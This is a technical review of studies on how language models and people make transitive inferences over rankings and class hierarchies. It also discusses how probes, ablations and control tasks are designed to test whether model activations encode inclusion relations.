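In their first experiment, Russin and colleagues asked 40 people which of two objects imaginary aliens preferred. Participants learned one ordering of seven pictures over 100 trials with feedback, each comparing two neighbours. One test then used the same pictures but hid the clues behind grey boxes, so participants had to answer from memory. Another used new pictures and displayed all the neighbouring relations. Accuracy rose with the distance between two pictures in the ordering in the memory test, but fell with it in the test with new pictures. Response times rose with distance only for the new pictures.

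Ten small transformers trained from scratch showed the same two opposite effects. Their training included worked chains of steps, so the results confirm what a step-by-step reasoner's errors look like, but can't show that a model would develop this strategy on its own.

Russin and colleagues tested 22 open-weight language models, with 1 billion to 70 billion parameters, on orderings of 11 items. The familiar questions used five real rankings, including countries by population and animals by body mass, and the prompt gave no premises. The new questions used made-up rankings of common first names by height or invented cities by population, and the prompt listed all ten relations between neighbouring items in scrambled order. Both kinds of question covered only the middle seven items. Every pair appeared once in a true statement and once in a false one, so a model that ignored the direction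 of the relation would score exactly 50%.

Four models did no better than chance on the familiar questions. Of the other 18, 15 became more accurate with distance on familiar orderings and less accurate with distance on new ones when they had to answer immediately.

The rise on familiar orderings is less surprising than the fall on new ones, because Russin and colleagues had used a pilot with one of the models, Qwen3-32B, to space the real items so that neighbours would be hard to tell apart and distant pairs easy. The fall on new orderings could have a simpler cause than step-by-step inference. A model that could only look up stated premises would be perfect at distance one and at chance from distance two onwards, so a straight line fitted to its scores would slope downwards. Since the count of 15 relies on fitted slopes, anyone repeating the test should also report the slope from distance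 two upwards.

Written reasoning gives a more direct measure of the steps a model needs. Russin and colleagues let the models reason for up to 1,024 tokens, cut the reasoning off at various points and asked for an answer. At each distance, they recorded the fewest reasoning tokens that brought accuracy to 90% of its maximum. In 18 of 19 models, new orderings required more tokens than familiar ones, and the number required for new orderings grew with distance.

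However, a model may reason step by step without showing this pattern. Russin and colleagues trained more small networks on four styles of written reasoning. Three styles required more steps for more distant pairs. In the fourth, the network wrote down its conclusion so far at each step instead of copying the next premise, and distant pairs needed slightly fewer steps than close ones. The researchers suggest that these networks may have learned a shortcut for inferring distant relations first. A model that works through the taxonomy by writing "every dax is a wug" and then "every dax is a zorp" is using the fourth style, so a step count that stays flat or falls with distance would not rule out step-by-step inference.

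### Premises that contradict prior knowledge

Premises about familiar items can contradict what a model already knows. A *content effect* is a change in reasoning accuracy caused by whether the premises agree with prior beliefs. Russin and colleagues explain it as competition between the two strategies. They compare *congruent* premises, which follow the real ordering, *reversed* premises, which invert it, and *shuffled* premises, which order the items arbitrarily. In all three conditions, the correct answer is the one that follows from the premises.

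Premises that reverse a stored ordering best distinguish inference from recall, because the two strategies always give opposite answers. When small networks that had often seen one ordering in training answered immediately, they scored below chance (about 50%) on reversed premises, except on questions about neighbouring items. They were evidently answering from the stored ordering rather than guessing. When they could reason first, they increasingly followed the premises, and they needed more steps for more distant pairs. They needed almost no steps when the premises matched the stored ordering.

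A second human experiment used eight statements about the weights of nine animals. The statements were all true for 49 participants and followed a shuffled ordering for 50 others. Accuracy rose with distance in the group with true statements and fell in the shuffled group. Even people who could see every premise seem to have relied on what they already knew when it agreed with the premises. Many more people in the shuffled group answered at chance. The researchers left participants who answered at chance out of the main analysis, but the differences between the groups remained significant with them included.

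The language models had explicit instructions to use only the comparisons in the prompt. Still, in 81 of 110 combinations of a model and a real-world ranking, accuracy was higher when the premises matched the ranking than when they reversed it. Models with better knowledge of a ranking tended to do worse when the premises reversed it. A larger reasoning budget improved accuracy on reversed premises in 98 of the 110 combinations.

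The same three conditions are easy to build for classes. Congruent premises would be "every dog is a mammal" and "every mammal is an animal". Reversed premises would be "every animal is a mammal" and "every mammal is a dog", which together imply that every animal is a dog. A model that accepts this conclusion can't have taken it from ordinary knowledge about animals, so reversed premises show whether the model can set that knowledge aside. The third condition uses invented words to remove prior knowledge from the test.

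### Disabling each strategy

If the strategies use different parts of a model, an intervention should be able to disrupt one strategy without disrupting the other. Russin and colleagues first looked for a direction in the activations that tracked an item's rank in the familiar ordering, and erased each item's position along that direction at every layer. Separately, they looked for attention heads that attended to the relevant premises during reasoning, and replaced each one's output with its average.

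In the small networks, erasing the rank direction greatly reduced accuracy on familiar orderings but left accuracy after reasoning largely intact. It also removed the bias towards the stored ordering when the premises were reversed. Disabling two of the 32 attention heads sharply reduced accuracy after reasoning but did not change accuracy on familiar orderings. As controls, the researchers erased a random direction and disabled randomly chosen heads.

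Qwen3-32B, the one large model they altered, showed the same pattern after they disabled 32 of its 4,096 heads. The evidence for this model is weaker because each result came from 90 trials, the control used only one random set of heads, and disabling 16 heads impaired reasoning for only one of the three rankings tested.

These interventions distinguish knowledge stored in the weights from information in the prompt, but they provide less evidence about how the model uses the premises. A model that built a new scale from all the premises would also need heads that attend to them, so disabling those heads would hurt its performance too. The evidence that the model works through the premises one link at a time comes mainly from the growing number of reasoning steps.

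### How training affects the strategy

Russin and colleagues expect a model to store ranks if it keeps meeting the same few orderings, and to learn to use premises if the orderings keep changing. They trained small networks on 100 orderings and varied how unevenly those orderings appeared. Networks that saw a more even mixture did worse on stored orderings and better on new ones. Over a broad range of intermediate mixtures, the same network could handle both stored and new orderings.

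But training on varied orderings doesn't always teach a network to combine premises. In *Relational reasoning and inductive bias in transformers and large language models*, Geerts, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained two-layer transformers to compare images from a seven-item ordering, using only questions about neighbours. When the ordering stayed the same throughout training, the network stored it in its weights, answered above chance at every distance, and showed the usual distance effect.

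Another network received a new ordering in every example, with all the neighbouring relations in the prompt. It learned to answer questions about neighbours but was at chance on more distant pairs unless they included an end item. Pairs with an end item need no transitive inference, because an item that appears with only one neighbour must be at one end. The network had learned to *match and copy*, which means it found the pair in the prompt that matched the question and repeated its label. Geerts and colleagues traced this to an *induction circuit*, a pair of attention layers that find an earlier match and copy what came after it.

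This failure doesn't show that the network was incapable of transitive inference. Nothing in its training indicated that the relation was transitive, and it could answer every training question by copying. When Geerts and colleagues added questions about distant pairs, the network learned to answer them from the prompt, though without a distance effect.

They also trained a network on linear regression, in which it had to infer a numerical rule from examples in the prompt, and then gave it orderings without further training. This network did make transitive inferences from the prompt, and it was more accurate on pairs that were farther apart in the ordering. It had no induction circuit, and its activations arranged pairs by that distance. A network can therefore build a scale from premises it has only just read. A model that handles an invented ordering correctly and does better on distant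 pairs may have done the same.

Geerts and colleagues looked for a similar tendency in large language models by prompting them to imagine the items either on a number line or on a circle, where "larger than" would eventually lead back to the start. The number line helped more than the circle in every model except the smallest, Gemma 1B, and it made the most difference when the premises contradicted real-world knowledge. The circle instruction may have been confusing, so this is weak evidence that the models represented the items as points on a line.

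Training models to write out their steps can lower accuracy. In *Boule or Baguette?*, Tong, Çakar and Pehlevan (2026) fine-tuned language models to judge whether statements in propositional logic were true. Some models learned to write a proof before answering, and others learned to answer directly. All of them were trained on statements with shorter proofs and tested on statements with longer ones. Writing proofs generally helped on *broad* problem sets, which contain many different statements of a given size. On *deep* and narrow sets, where proofs take many steps but statements vary little, direct answers did better by as much as 50 percentage points, largely because models often failed to finish their proofs. A model that writes out its reasoning may therefore fail on a long inclusion chain because it can't manage a long text, even if it can carry out each inference.

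Tong and colleagues also built a small task that is closer to the taxonomy than an ordinary ranking is. It has several parallel chains of symbols, and symbols on different chains are incomparable. A one-layer transformer learned relations up to a certain distance and then had to judge more distant pairs. As the number of chains grew, the version that answered directly got much worse, but the version that first listed every symbol on the second item's chain did not. The direct version had the advantage on long chains. Doubling the network's width doubled the chain length that the direct version could learn, but multiplied it by only about 1.4 for the listing version.

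However, the false examples in this task mostly paired symbols from different chains. A network could do well by checking whether two symbols were on the same chain, without learning which came first. In the taxonomy, that network would correctly reject "every dax is a fep" but wrongly accept "every wug is a dax". Rankings have the opposite limitation, because they include reversed pairs but no incomparable ones.

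### Inheritance by class or by resemblance

Class membership lets us infer properties as well as other memberships. If all dogs have a certain hormone, then corgis have it too. Psychologists call this inference *property inheritance*. People may make it by looking up which class contains which, or by judging how similar the two classes are. In 1998 Steven Sloman found that people were more willing to extend a new property from birds to robins than from birds to penguins, although they agreed that penguins are birds.

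Rodriguez, Mueller and Misra (2024), in *Characterizing the Role of Similarity in the Property Inferences of Language Models*, tested whether language models show the same tendency by asking questions such as "Given that dogs are daxable, is it true that corgis are daxable?" They used 2,016 pairs of a class and one of its members, and the same number of pairs in which the second item was not a member. Half of the non-members were very similar to the class and half very dissimilar.

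This design separates category membership from similarity because the two sometimes conflict. The researchers measured similarity from text and, separately, from people's judgements of which of three objects was the odd one out. On the second measure, bees scored 0.92 for similarity to birds and penguins only 0.82. A system that relied on similarity alone would be more likely to extend a property of birds to bees than to penguins.

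Four models with 2 to 9 billion parameters gave the answer that matched class membership on 79% to 90% of questions, compared with 50% for guessing. Their answers also depended on the property. When the premise mentioned one invented property and the question another, they favoured "no" at least 83% of the time.

Similarity still affected the answers. Its correlation with the models' preference for "yes" was between 0.59 and 0.68 when similarity was measured from human judgements, and between 0.26 and 0.42 when it was measured from text. Some of this correlation could come from membership itself, since members tend to resemble their class. But even among members alone, the models were on average more inclined to say yes to similar items than to dissimilar ones, and the same was true among non-members. Average preferences for "yes" were largely above 50% for members and seldom above 50% for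 non-members, even similar ones. Membership thus had more influence on which answer the models preferred, and similarity made that preference stronger or weaker.

Rodriguez and colleagues then looked for the part of an activation that carried the membership judgement. They used distributed alignment search to learn, from training examples, which directions in the activation to replace. They then patched only those directions between a prompt about a member and one about a non-member. At the best location, the model's answer matched the one predicted by class membership in 80% to 90% of cases.

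They repeated the test on dissimilar members and similar non-members. The success rate fell to 63–67% when similarity was measured from human judgements, and to 81–85% with the text-based measure. The researchers conclude that the models' representations entangle taxonomy with similarity. But some of the drop may come from mistakes in the models' ordinary answers, which are likely to be worst on these pairs. Even an intervention that transferred a model's judgement perfectly would transfer its mistakes too.

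The premise always concerned the broader class, so the models never had to decide whether a property of robins extends to all birds. Asking this would help distinguish inference from similarity, because similarity, as measured here, is the same in both directions, while inclusion isn't. An investigator could test both directions with invented classes and also vary how much those classes resemble one another. For example, the prompt could describe daxes as blicks that are unlike most other blicks, and feps as similar to blicks in colour, size and habitat, without saying that feps are blicks. A new property of all blicks should still extend to daxes, but the premises don't guarantee that it extends to feps.

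### From a ranking to a taxonomy

Much of this also applies to inclusion. Inclusion is transitive, its premises can be stated one link at a time, and classes on the same chain have a clear symbolic distance. Investigators can therefore vary distance, premise order, agreement with prior knowledge and reasoning budget as they would for a ranking. Russin and colleagues tested only rankings, but the earlier human studies they cite in connection with the reverse distance effect include Barrouillet (1996) on inclusion between sets.

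A ranking differs from class inclusion mainly in being a *total order*, in which any two items have a definite order, while inclusion is only a *partial order*. If Max is not taller than Zoe in a ranking without ties, Zoe must be taller than Max. But if the premises don't place every dax among the feps, nothing follows about whether every fep is a dax. A system that finds no daxes below "fep" and concludes that "dax" lies above it is using a rule that works for heights but not for classes. Premises that show Max is taller than Zoe also rule out the reverse, whereas premises that show every dax is a fep usually leave open whether every fep is a dax.

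Incomparable pairs have no obvious distance either, so Tong and colleagues count how far each symbol is from the start of its own chain and take the difference. The same measure works for parallel chains of classes. It is useful because a system that compares stored levels of generality (the one-number shortcut with some noise added) should make more errors as the difference grows. For instance, such a system would be more likely to wrongly accept that a class on one chain is included in a class on the other when the first is very narrow and the second very broad than when the two are at nearly the same level.

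A system that follows premises should not make that mistake. To decide whether every X is a Y, it can start at X and move to broader classes until it finds Y or reaches the top of the chain. When the correct answer is no, it always reaches the top, so the number of steps depends only on X. A system that relies on symmetric similarity, weakening with each link, would produce a different pattern. The table shows how accuracy should change as Y moves further from a fixed X in a taxonomy with two separate chains.

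| Type of question | Compares levels of generality | Follows premises upwards from X | Judges resemblance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every X is a Y (true) | rises | falls | falls |
| Converse, with Y below X | rises | no change | rises |
| Incomparable pair, with Y at a higher level than X | falls | no change | no change |

Testing the converses of true conclusions shows whether a system is following premises or judging resemblance. Accuracy on the true conclusions alone can't show this, because it falls with distance in both cases. The investigator should also repeat the comparison with Y fixed and X moving, because a system could start at Y and work downwards.

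Two chains of nine invented classes each would be enough for this test. If the questions leave out the two end classes of each chain, seven classes remain in each, with distances from one to six. They form 182 ordered pairs: 12 stated inclusions, 30 derived inclusions, 42 converses and 98 incomparable pairs, with one class from each chain. A model that always answered no would score 77% on the full set.

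## Training probes for hierarchy and inclusion

A model's errors can suggest how it handles an inclusion chain, but they don't show whether its activations encode that every dax is a wug. To test this, an investigator can train a probe on pairs of activations, one for each class, to predict whether the first class is included in the second. Most published work of this kind uses real words. Linguists call "animal" a *hypernym* of "dog", "dog" a *hyponym* of "animal", and the relation *hypernymy*.

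### Choosing words, contexts and activations

The correct answers usually come from WordNet, a database of relations between the senses of English words. Senses matter because "bat" can mean a mammal or a piece of sports equipment. In *Relation Geometry in Semantic Space of Language Models*, Cao, Yamada and colleagues (2026) took their nouns from SemCor, a set of articles in which people had marked the WordNet sense of each word by hand. This gave them 68,228 occurrences of nouns in ordinary sentences.

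When two words come from the same sentence, its wording can reveal how they are related. A probe given "dogs" and "animals" from "dogs and other animals" may pick up traces of that phrase instead of anything the model has learned about dogs. Cao and colleagues describe a 2021 study by Tomasz Limisiewicz and David Mareček of BERT, an early transformer that uses the words on both sides of each token. About twenty dimensions of BERT's vectors were enough to predict how far apart two words are in WordNet's hierarchy, but the study covered only words in the same sentence. Cao and colleagues discarded same-sentence pairs and combined only vectors from different sentences. They took the vectors from each model's last layer and, when a model had split a word into several tokens, averaged the tokens' vectors.

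Invented classes need a different setup because the model can learn how they relate only from the prompt. At "dax" in the first premise, a left-to-right model has not yet processed "wug", so its activations there can't reflect how the two classes relate. One solution is to list all the classes again after the last premise and take the activations from that list. The order of the list should vary between prompts, or the probe could learn that earlier words name narrower classes.

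### Turning two vectors into a score

Suppose e_w is the vector for the first word and e_v the vector for the second. The simplest way to combine them is *concatenation*, which joins them end to end. A linear probe then computes

score(w, v) = a·e_w + b·e_v + c,

where training sets the weights a, b and c, and the probe answers yes if the score is above zero. This formula rates the two words separately and adds the ratings, so it can't tell whether they belong together. For any four words,

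score(dog, animal) + score(chair, furniture) = score(dog, furniture) + score(chair, animal).

If the probe correctly accepts both pairs on the left, the total is positive, so it must also accept at least one of the false pairs on the right. A probe with a hidden layer can avoid this problem but can also memorise much more.

*Subtraction* gives a linear probe the difference between the vectors, so that score(w, v) = u·(e_v − e_w) + c. The product u·e is a single number for each word, so this probe is the one-number generality system from the behavioural tests. The constant c sets the margin, and the probe has the same trouble with incomparable pairs. Subtraction also assumes that a relation corresponds to roughly the same direction everywhere in the vector space. Cao and colleagues cite a 2025 study in which Mattia Proietti and Alessandro Lenci looked for such a direction for the part-whole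 relation and found one only within certain categories, such as vehicles and mammals.

A *bilinear* probe multiplies the two vectors through a matrix of weights, with a separate matrix W_r for each relation r:

score_r(w, v) = e_wᵀ W_r e_v.

The first word now determines how the probe scores the second. For "dog", the probe computes the vector W_rᵀ e_dog and measures how far each candidate lies in that direction. "Chair" gives a different direction, so the probe can accept "animal" for "dog" and "furniture" for "chair" without also accepting "furniture" for "dog" or "animal" for "chair".

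The score can also depend on the order of the words. Swapping them changes it by

e_wᵀ W_r e_v − e_vᵀ W_r e_w = e_wᵀ (W_r − W_rᵀ) e_v,

which is always zero if W_r is symmetric but need not be otherwise. In two dimensions, let the vector for "dax" be (1, 0) and the vector for "blick" be (0, 1). If W has a 1 in the first row and second column and zeros elsewhere, the score is 1 for (dax, blick) and 0 for (blick, dax).

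| Method | Score | Effect of swapping the words | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, concatenation | a·e_w + b·e_v + c | score can change | rates each word separately |
| Linear, subtraction | u·(e_v − e_w) + c | first term changes sign | puts all words on one scale |
| Bilinear | e_wᵀ W_r e_v | score can change unless W_r is symmetric | has very many weights |

A bilinear probe doesn't have to be transitive. If the vector for a third word, "wug", is at right angles to those for "dax" and "blick", the matrix has a separate entry for each ordered pair. Training can set the entries for (dax, blick) and (blick, wug) to 1 and leave the entry for (dax, wug) at zero. This freedom makes transitivity a real test, but it also lets the probe act as a lookup table. With 4,096-dimensional vectors, each matrix has about 16.8 million weights and can fit any set of answers for up to 4,096 words,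 provided that no word's vector is a weighted sum of the others.

### Memorised words

A probe can memorise words, so its accuracy may depend heavily on whether its training data included the test words. In *On the Systematicity of Probing Contextualized Word Representations*, Ravichander, Hovy and colleagues (2020) tested this with hypernymy in BERT, using a probe with one hidden layer. According to Cao and colleagues, the probe's accuracy was above 0.90 when only the hypernym was missing from its training data, but below 0.60, close to chance, when both words were missing. Ravichander and colleagues concluded that BERT's vectors did not consistently reflect hypernymy. Their test had only 576 pairs, all of words with a single sense, so the result may not apply to ambiguous words. It also may not apply to later models.

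The remedy is to divide the words, not just the pairs, between training and test. If "body" and "leg" appear in training, no test pair should contain "body", "bodies", "leg" or "legs". This means discarding any pair that combines a training word with a test word, which can remove much of the data. Cao and colleagues divided the words into four groups, tested on each group in turn after training on the other three, and repeated this ten times with different divisions.

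Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a way to measure memorisation directly. Their *control task* gives each word a random label that stays the same wherever the word appears. In their main example, the real task was to identify a word's part of speech from 45 possible tags, while the control task might label every occurrence of "run" as an adjective. The labels have no linguistic pattern, so the probe can succeed only by recognising each word and memorising its label. *Selectivity* is the difference in accuracy:

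selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task.

On vectors from ELMo, a language model older than BERT, a linear probe and one with a hidden layer were almost equally accurate, at 97.2% and 97.3%. But on the control task, which shows how much a probe can memorise, the linear probe scored 71.2% and the other scored 92.8%, so their selectivities were 26.0 and 4.5 points. When the task was to find which word in a sentence another word depends on, a bilinear probe scored 89.0%, and 82.4% on the control task.

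Hewitt and Liang raised selectivity by making the probes smaller. Reducing the hidden layer from 1,000 units to 10 increased selectivity on parts of speech from 4.5 to 16.6 points and lowered accuracy by only 0.1 points. Penalising large weights and training on fewer examples also helped in some cases. Dropout, which randomly disables inputs or units during training, did not consistently help. However, a smaller probe may miss information that the activations contain in a more complicated form, so its failure is weaker evidence that the information is absent.

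When a probe has low selectivity, an investigator can't tell whether it relied on the property or on something else, as *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) explains. Low selectivity therefore doesn't prove that the probe memorised the answers to the real task. Selectivity also depends on how easily the probe can identify individual words from the activations. In *Probing via Prompting* (2022), a method that probes a model by prompting it scored 74.48% on the control task for parts of speech, which made it look less selective than the alternatives, although another of the paper's tests had indicated the opposite. The researchers questioned the assumption that success on random labels must come from the probe alone and not from the model's own representations.

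A control task is also uninformative when the test words are all new, because the probe has never seen their random labels and can only guess. Cao and colleagues therefore used a different control, which Yonatan Belinkov recommended in a 2022 survey of probing. They trained a second probe on random vectors, from which it could learn only how common each relation was. They then subtracted its score from the real probe's score and called the result the *controlled* score.

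Random vectors are an incomplete control because real vectors may indicate that "animal" names a broad class without indicating that dogs belong to it. To test whether a probe relies on this shortcut, an investigator needs false pairs made from the same words as the true ones, such as "every dog is a piece of furniture" and "every chair is an animal". With invented classes, the false pairs should include converses of the true pairs and pairs in which neither class includes the other.

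### Derived pairs in the training data

A probe for transitivity needs a further restriction. Suppose the investigator wants to know whether the activations for "dax" and "wug" reflect an inclusion that follows only from the two premises. The training data can give away the result in three ways:

- If the training data include (dax, wug) with the label "included", the probe has already seen the test item.
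- If they include (wug, dax) with the label "includes", the probe has seen the same fact in reverse.
- If they include derived pairs from other chains, such as (fep, zorp), training has taught the probe to count classes two steps apart as included.

The third kind of leak, including derived pairs in training, is easy to miss because the test pairs are all new. Cao and colleagues describe a 2022 study by Ruixi Lin and Hwee Tou Ng that has this leak. Lin and Ng used about 4,000 pairs with senses and example sentences from WordNet. Their probe gave each test pair the label of the most similar training pair. When it classified both links of a chain correctly, it also classified the derived pair correctly about 80% of the time. Because the probe's training included derived pairs, this result doesn't show that vectors for direct pairs are enough to recover transitivity.

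The 80% also needs a comparison, because a probe that recognised 80% of all true pairs, with independent errors, would get the same result without any tendency to respect chains. The investigator should therefore compare accuracy on derived pairs between chains where the probe got both links right and chains where it got at least one wrong. Only a higher score in the first group would suggest that the probe's answers depend on one another.

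Training only on direct pairs removes the leak but leaves a probe's failure ambiguous. The pairs (dax, blick) and (blick, wug) fit both "lies inside" and "lies immediately inside". A probe that learned the second relation would reject (dax, wug) even if the activations carried full information about inclusion. With invented classes, the probe might also learn that two words appeared in the same premise. An investigator can train a second probe on pairs one or two steps apart and test it on longer distances. Success would show that the information extends beyond the training distances, but not that it follows from the direct relations alone.

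### Six relations in three kinds of model

Cao and colleagues applied these restrictions to six relations, which were hypernymy, its reverse hyponymy, whole-to-part, part-to-whole, synonymy and antonymy. A seventh label covered unrelated pairs. One bilinear probe scored all seven labels and chose the label with the highest score. The training data contained only direct pairs of hypernyms and hyponyms, each in only one order. The 3,571 direct hypernym pairs, counting each pair of senses once, supplied about 770,000 pairs of vectors because the words occurred in many sentences.

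The three language models differ in how they learned to predict text. LLaMA-3.1-8B predicts the next token from those before it. ModernBERT-large fills in masked words using the text on both sides. LLaDA-8B-Base also uses both sides, but as a diffusion model it generates text by filling in masked positions over several steps. For comparison, the researchers used fastText, an older method that gives each word the same vector in every sentence.

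Their main score was *F1*, which combines the share of predicted pairs that are correct with the share of true pairs the probe finds. They measured directionality separately, counting a pair as correct only if the probe predicted both, say, hypernymy for (dog, animal) and hyponymy for (animal, dog). For transitivity, they calculated F1 on 40,085 derived pairs between two and nine steps apart. The table gives the controlled scores for inclusion, where zero means no better than random vectors.

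| Test | LLaMA | ModernBERT | LLaDA | fastText |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct hypernyms | 0.25 | 0.23 | 0.19 | 0.12 |
| Direct hyponyms | 0.22 | 0.20 | 0.16 | 0.13 |
| Hypernyms, right in both orders | 0.18 | 0.12 | 0.04 | 0.06 |
| Hyponyms, right in both orders | 0.17 | 0.13 | 0.06 | 0.11 |
| Derived hypernyms | 0.15 | 0.11 | −0.02 | −0.06 |
| Derived hyponyms | 0.12 | 0.06 | −0.06 | −0.16 |

The probe could recover some information about inclusion from all three models, but not reliably. Even for LLaMA, it classified only a quarter of direct hypernym pairs correctly in both orders before the random score was subtracted. This measure doesn't separate a failure to recognise the relation from a failure to reverse it. The share of pairs classified correctly in one order that were also correct in the other would help to distinguish the two. Nothing in the probe guaranteed that its answers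 for the two orders would agree. They would always agree if the matrices for each relation and its reverse were transposes of each other and the matrices for synonymy, antonymy and unrelated pairs were all symmetric. Training did not impose these constraints, and it never showed the probe the same pair of senses in both orders.

Directionality scores were mostly lower for the other relations. With LLaMA's vectors, the controlled F1 was 0.27 for wholes and 0.21 for parts, but the directionality score for both was 0.07. No language model scored above 0.15 on synonymy or antonymy, and none had a directionality score above 0.05 on either. fastText had the best score on antonymy, 0.16. Cao and colleagues suggest that antonymy depends more on the particular words than the other relations do, and that fastText has especially rich information about those words.

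Scores on derived pairs fell as the number of steps grew. LLaMA's controlled score stayed above 0.10 from two to six steps and fell below zero at nine. Before the subtraction, its average scores were 0.55 for hypernyms and 0.54 for hyponyms, but random vectors scored about 0.4. Random vectors scored this high because the test contained only hypernyms and hyponyms, in equal numbers, and these were the two most common labels in training.

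The test contains no unrelated or incomparable pairs, so it can't show whether the probe would wrongly accept "every dog is a piece of furniture". A probe that compared levels of generality could do well on it, but that strategy should become more accurate for more distant pairs, and the scores fell. The decline fits Cao and colleagues' explanation that distant pairs appear in less similar contexts, but it would also fit a probe that had learned to recognise only immediate hypernyms.

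Cao and colleagues then removed different kinds of information and trained new probes. To remove the word itself, they hid it from ModernBERT and LLaDA and used the activation just before it in LLaMA. To remove the context, they changed the attention weights so that each token attended only to itself or equally to all tokens. For direct hypernyms in LLaMA, removing the word lowered the score by 0.17 on average, and removing the context lowered it by 0.06. For derived hypernyms, removing the word lowered the score by 0.24, while removing the correct context raised it by 0.07. ModernBERT and LLaDA depended more on context for direct pairs.

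The information the probe found in LLaMA therefore came mostly from knowledge associated with the word. "Dax" and "blick" have almost no such knowledge associated with them, so these results don't predict how well a probe would do on an invented taxonomy. Conversely, a model whose vectors encode real hypernymy poorly might still represent inclusions stated in its prompt.

### Probes for trees

Some newer probes cover structures that the prompt introduces. In *H-Probes* (2026), Dawes, Sharma and colleagues gave models a drawing of a small tree with randomly numbered nodes and asked for the shortest path between two or three of them. They recorded activations at the node numbers in the models' final answers. Before training the probes, they reduced the activations to their ten main directions of variation, known as *principal components*, so that the probes had few weights with which to memorise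 the training data.

The distance probe learned a matrix B such that the length of B(x_i − x_j) matched the number of steps between nodes i and j in the tree. A separate linear probe predicted depth, the number of steps from the root. In the taxonomy, zorp is the root, wug has depth 1, blick and fep have depth 2, and dax has depth 3. Tree distance is the same in both directions, but together with depth it determines inclusion. Class X lies inside class Y exactly when

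distance(X, Y) = depth(X) − depth(Y),

provided that the classes form a tree and X and Y are different. Dax and zorp are three steps apart and differ in depth by three, so every dax is a zorp. Dax and fep are also three steps apart but differ in depth by only one, so neither lies inside the other.

Dawes and colleagues tested models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters. The probes for distance and depth did better than they did with shuffled node labels, and they also did better when the model had found the right path. The 14-billion-parameter reasoning model found the right path in 88.5% of cases. Distance probes trained on trees of depth one or two also worked on trees of depth three or four, but depth probes transferred less well.

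Shuffled labels do not rule out the possibility that a distance probe succeeds by measuring how far apart the node numbers are in the text. The model writes the nodes in path order, and on a shortest path, two nodes that are three places apart in the answer are always three steps apart in the tree. Measuring text distance would therefore work on deeper trees too, and it would work better on correct paths than on incorrect ones.

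*Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) describes controls for a similar problem. Its probes predicted whether patching an activation from a given point in a chain of reasoning would succeed, and patching succeeded more often with earlier activations. One control gave all activations at the same position a single random label, to measure how well a probe could do using position alone. Another shuffled the real labels among activations at the same position. The real probes outperformed the second control in all 50 cases. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, the average difference was 0.284 for one model and 0.263 for the other.

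An investigator could adapt this to the trees by shuffling the tree distances among pairs of nodes that are the same number of places apart in the answer. This works only if the tree distances among those pairs vary, which requires paths that backtrack. When the model leaves a node and returns to it, the two mentions are several places apart in the text but refer to the same node. A probe that reads tree distance should give zero for them, unlike one that reads position.

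Dawes and colleagues also tested whether the model needed the directions their probes had found. At one layer of the 14-billion-parameter model, they removed the part of each activation along six of these directions and had the model answer again. Its accuracy fell about as much as when they removed the six main directions of variation in its activations during reasoning. They repeated the test on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, using graphs of reasoning steps that another language model had drawn up. On questions the reasoning model had originally answered correctly, removing the distance directions lowered its accuracy by 5.49 points, while removing random directions lowered it by 2.75 points. For a chat model of the same size, the figures were 33.77 and 6.23 points.

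These comparisons suggest that the directions matter more than random ones, but removing an activation's main directions could damage many computations besides those involving hierarchy. The layers also came from a search for good results, with no held-out data to check them, so the best scores are probably somewhat optimistic. A third set of examples, used only to choose the layer, would remove that bias.

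### Probes for reasoning graphs

A hierarchy of classes differs from the structure of an argument about them. In a *reasoning graph*, each node is a statement, and arrows lead from premises to the conclusions they support. In a proof that every dax is a zorp, "every dax is a blick" and "every blick is a wug" support "every dax is a wug". That statement and "every wug is a zorp" then support the final conclusion. A node's depth depends on its place in the proof, not on how general its classes are.

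Zhong, He and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Think with DAGs*, built directed acyclic graphs (DAGs), whose arrows never lead back to where they started, from proofs in ProofWriter, a set of logic problems written in simple English. They gave the model the facts and rules, followed by only one statement from the proof, and averaged the activations over that statement. Separate probes predicted the statement's depth, its distance from other statements, and whether a single inference connected it to them. Each probe used only one direction in the activations, which limited how much it could memorise.

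In the first of their three controls, the model saw the statement without the facts and rules. In the second, the probe received only word counts. In the third, the correct answers were shuffled. In Qwen3-14B, the real probes clearly outperformed all three controls and did best around layer 25. The control without the facts and rules retained a little accuracy, while shuffling the answers removed nearly all of it. These results indicate that the model combined the statement with the surrounding text, even though there was no proof to copy.

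The probe for direct connections may have learned little beyond depth. In the test data, 5,425 of the 6,026 pairs of statements one level apart had a direct connection, but only 1,173 of the 11,878 pairs two to five levels apart did. A rule that connected every pair one level apart, and no others, would reach an F1 of about 0.86 on these pairs. A better test would compare pairs with the same difference in depth, so that the probe has to identify which premise supports which conclusion. The distance probe has a related limitation. Zhong and colleagues left out pairs with no path between them, so this probe never had to detect that two statements lie on separate branches.

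They also tried to change the model's reasoning. Partway through a written answer from Qwen3-4B, they slightly altered the activations at statements from the proof so that the probes' predictions moved closer to the correct graph, then let the model continue. They ran three continuations for each of 121 problems that the model had originally got wrong. Without any alteration, 47 of the 363 continuations reached the right answer. Altering the activations at one point raised this to 63, and altering them at three points raised it to 73. On 121 problems that the model had originally got right, the number of correct continuations hardly changed.

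This is some evidence that the altered activations affect the answer, but the results include no comparison with random changes of the same size. Even damaging an activation can correct some wrong answers. When Dawes and colleagues removed random directions in a test on finding common ancestors in trees, the model corrected 11 of its 49 wrong answers. Zhong and colleagues also used the correct graph to make their changes. The answer is the final node in that graph, so the changes may have given the model information about the answer. Steering towards an equally well-formed but incorrect graph would help to separate these explanations.

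### Information the model may not use

A probe can also decode information that the task doesn't require. If a prompt contains the taxonomy but the task is only to count the sentences, the activations may still reflect that every dax is a wug. Ravichander and colleagues described this problem in 2021, and Belinkov's survey also discusses it. Controls for memorisation don't solve it, because the information may be present and the probe may decode it correctly.

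An investigator can test the probe on prompts that require the relation and on prompts that contain the same premises but don't require it. If the probe does equally well on both, its accuracy is weak evidence of how the model answers. Higher accuracy when the task requires the relation would be more informative, but the model could still compute the relation and then answer without using it.

*H-Probes* contains two examples of this gap. When Dawes and colleagues kept 50 principal components instead of ten, the depth and distance probes became substantially more accurate, but removing the directions the probes found affected the model's output much less than it had with ten. The more accurate probes had apparently picked up information that mattered less to the answer.

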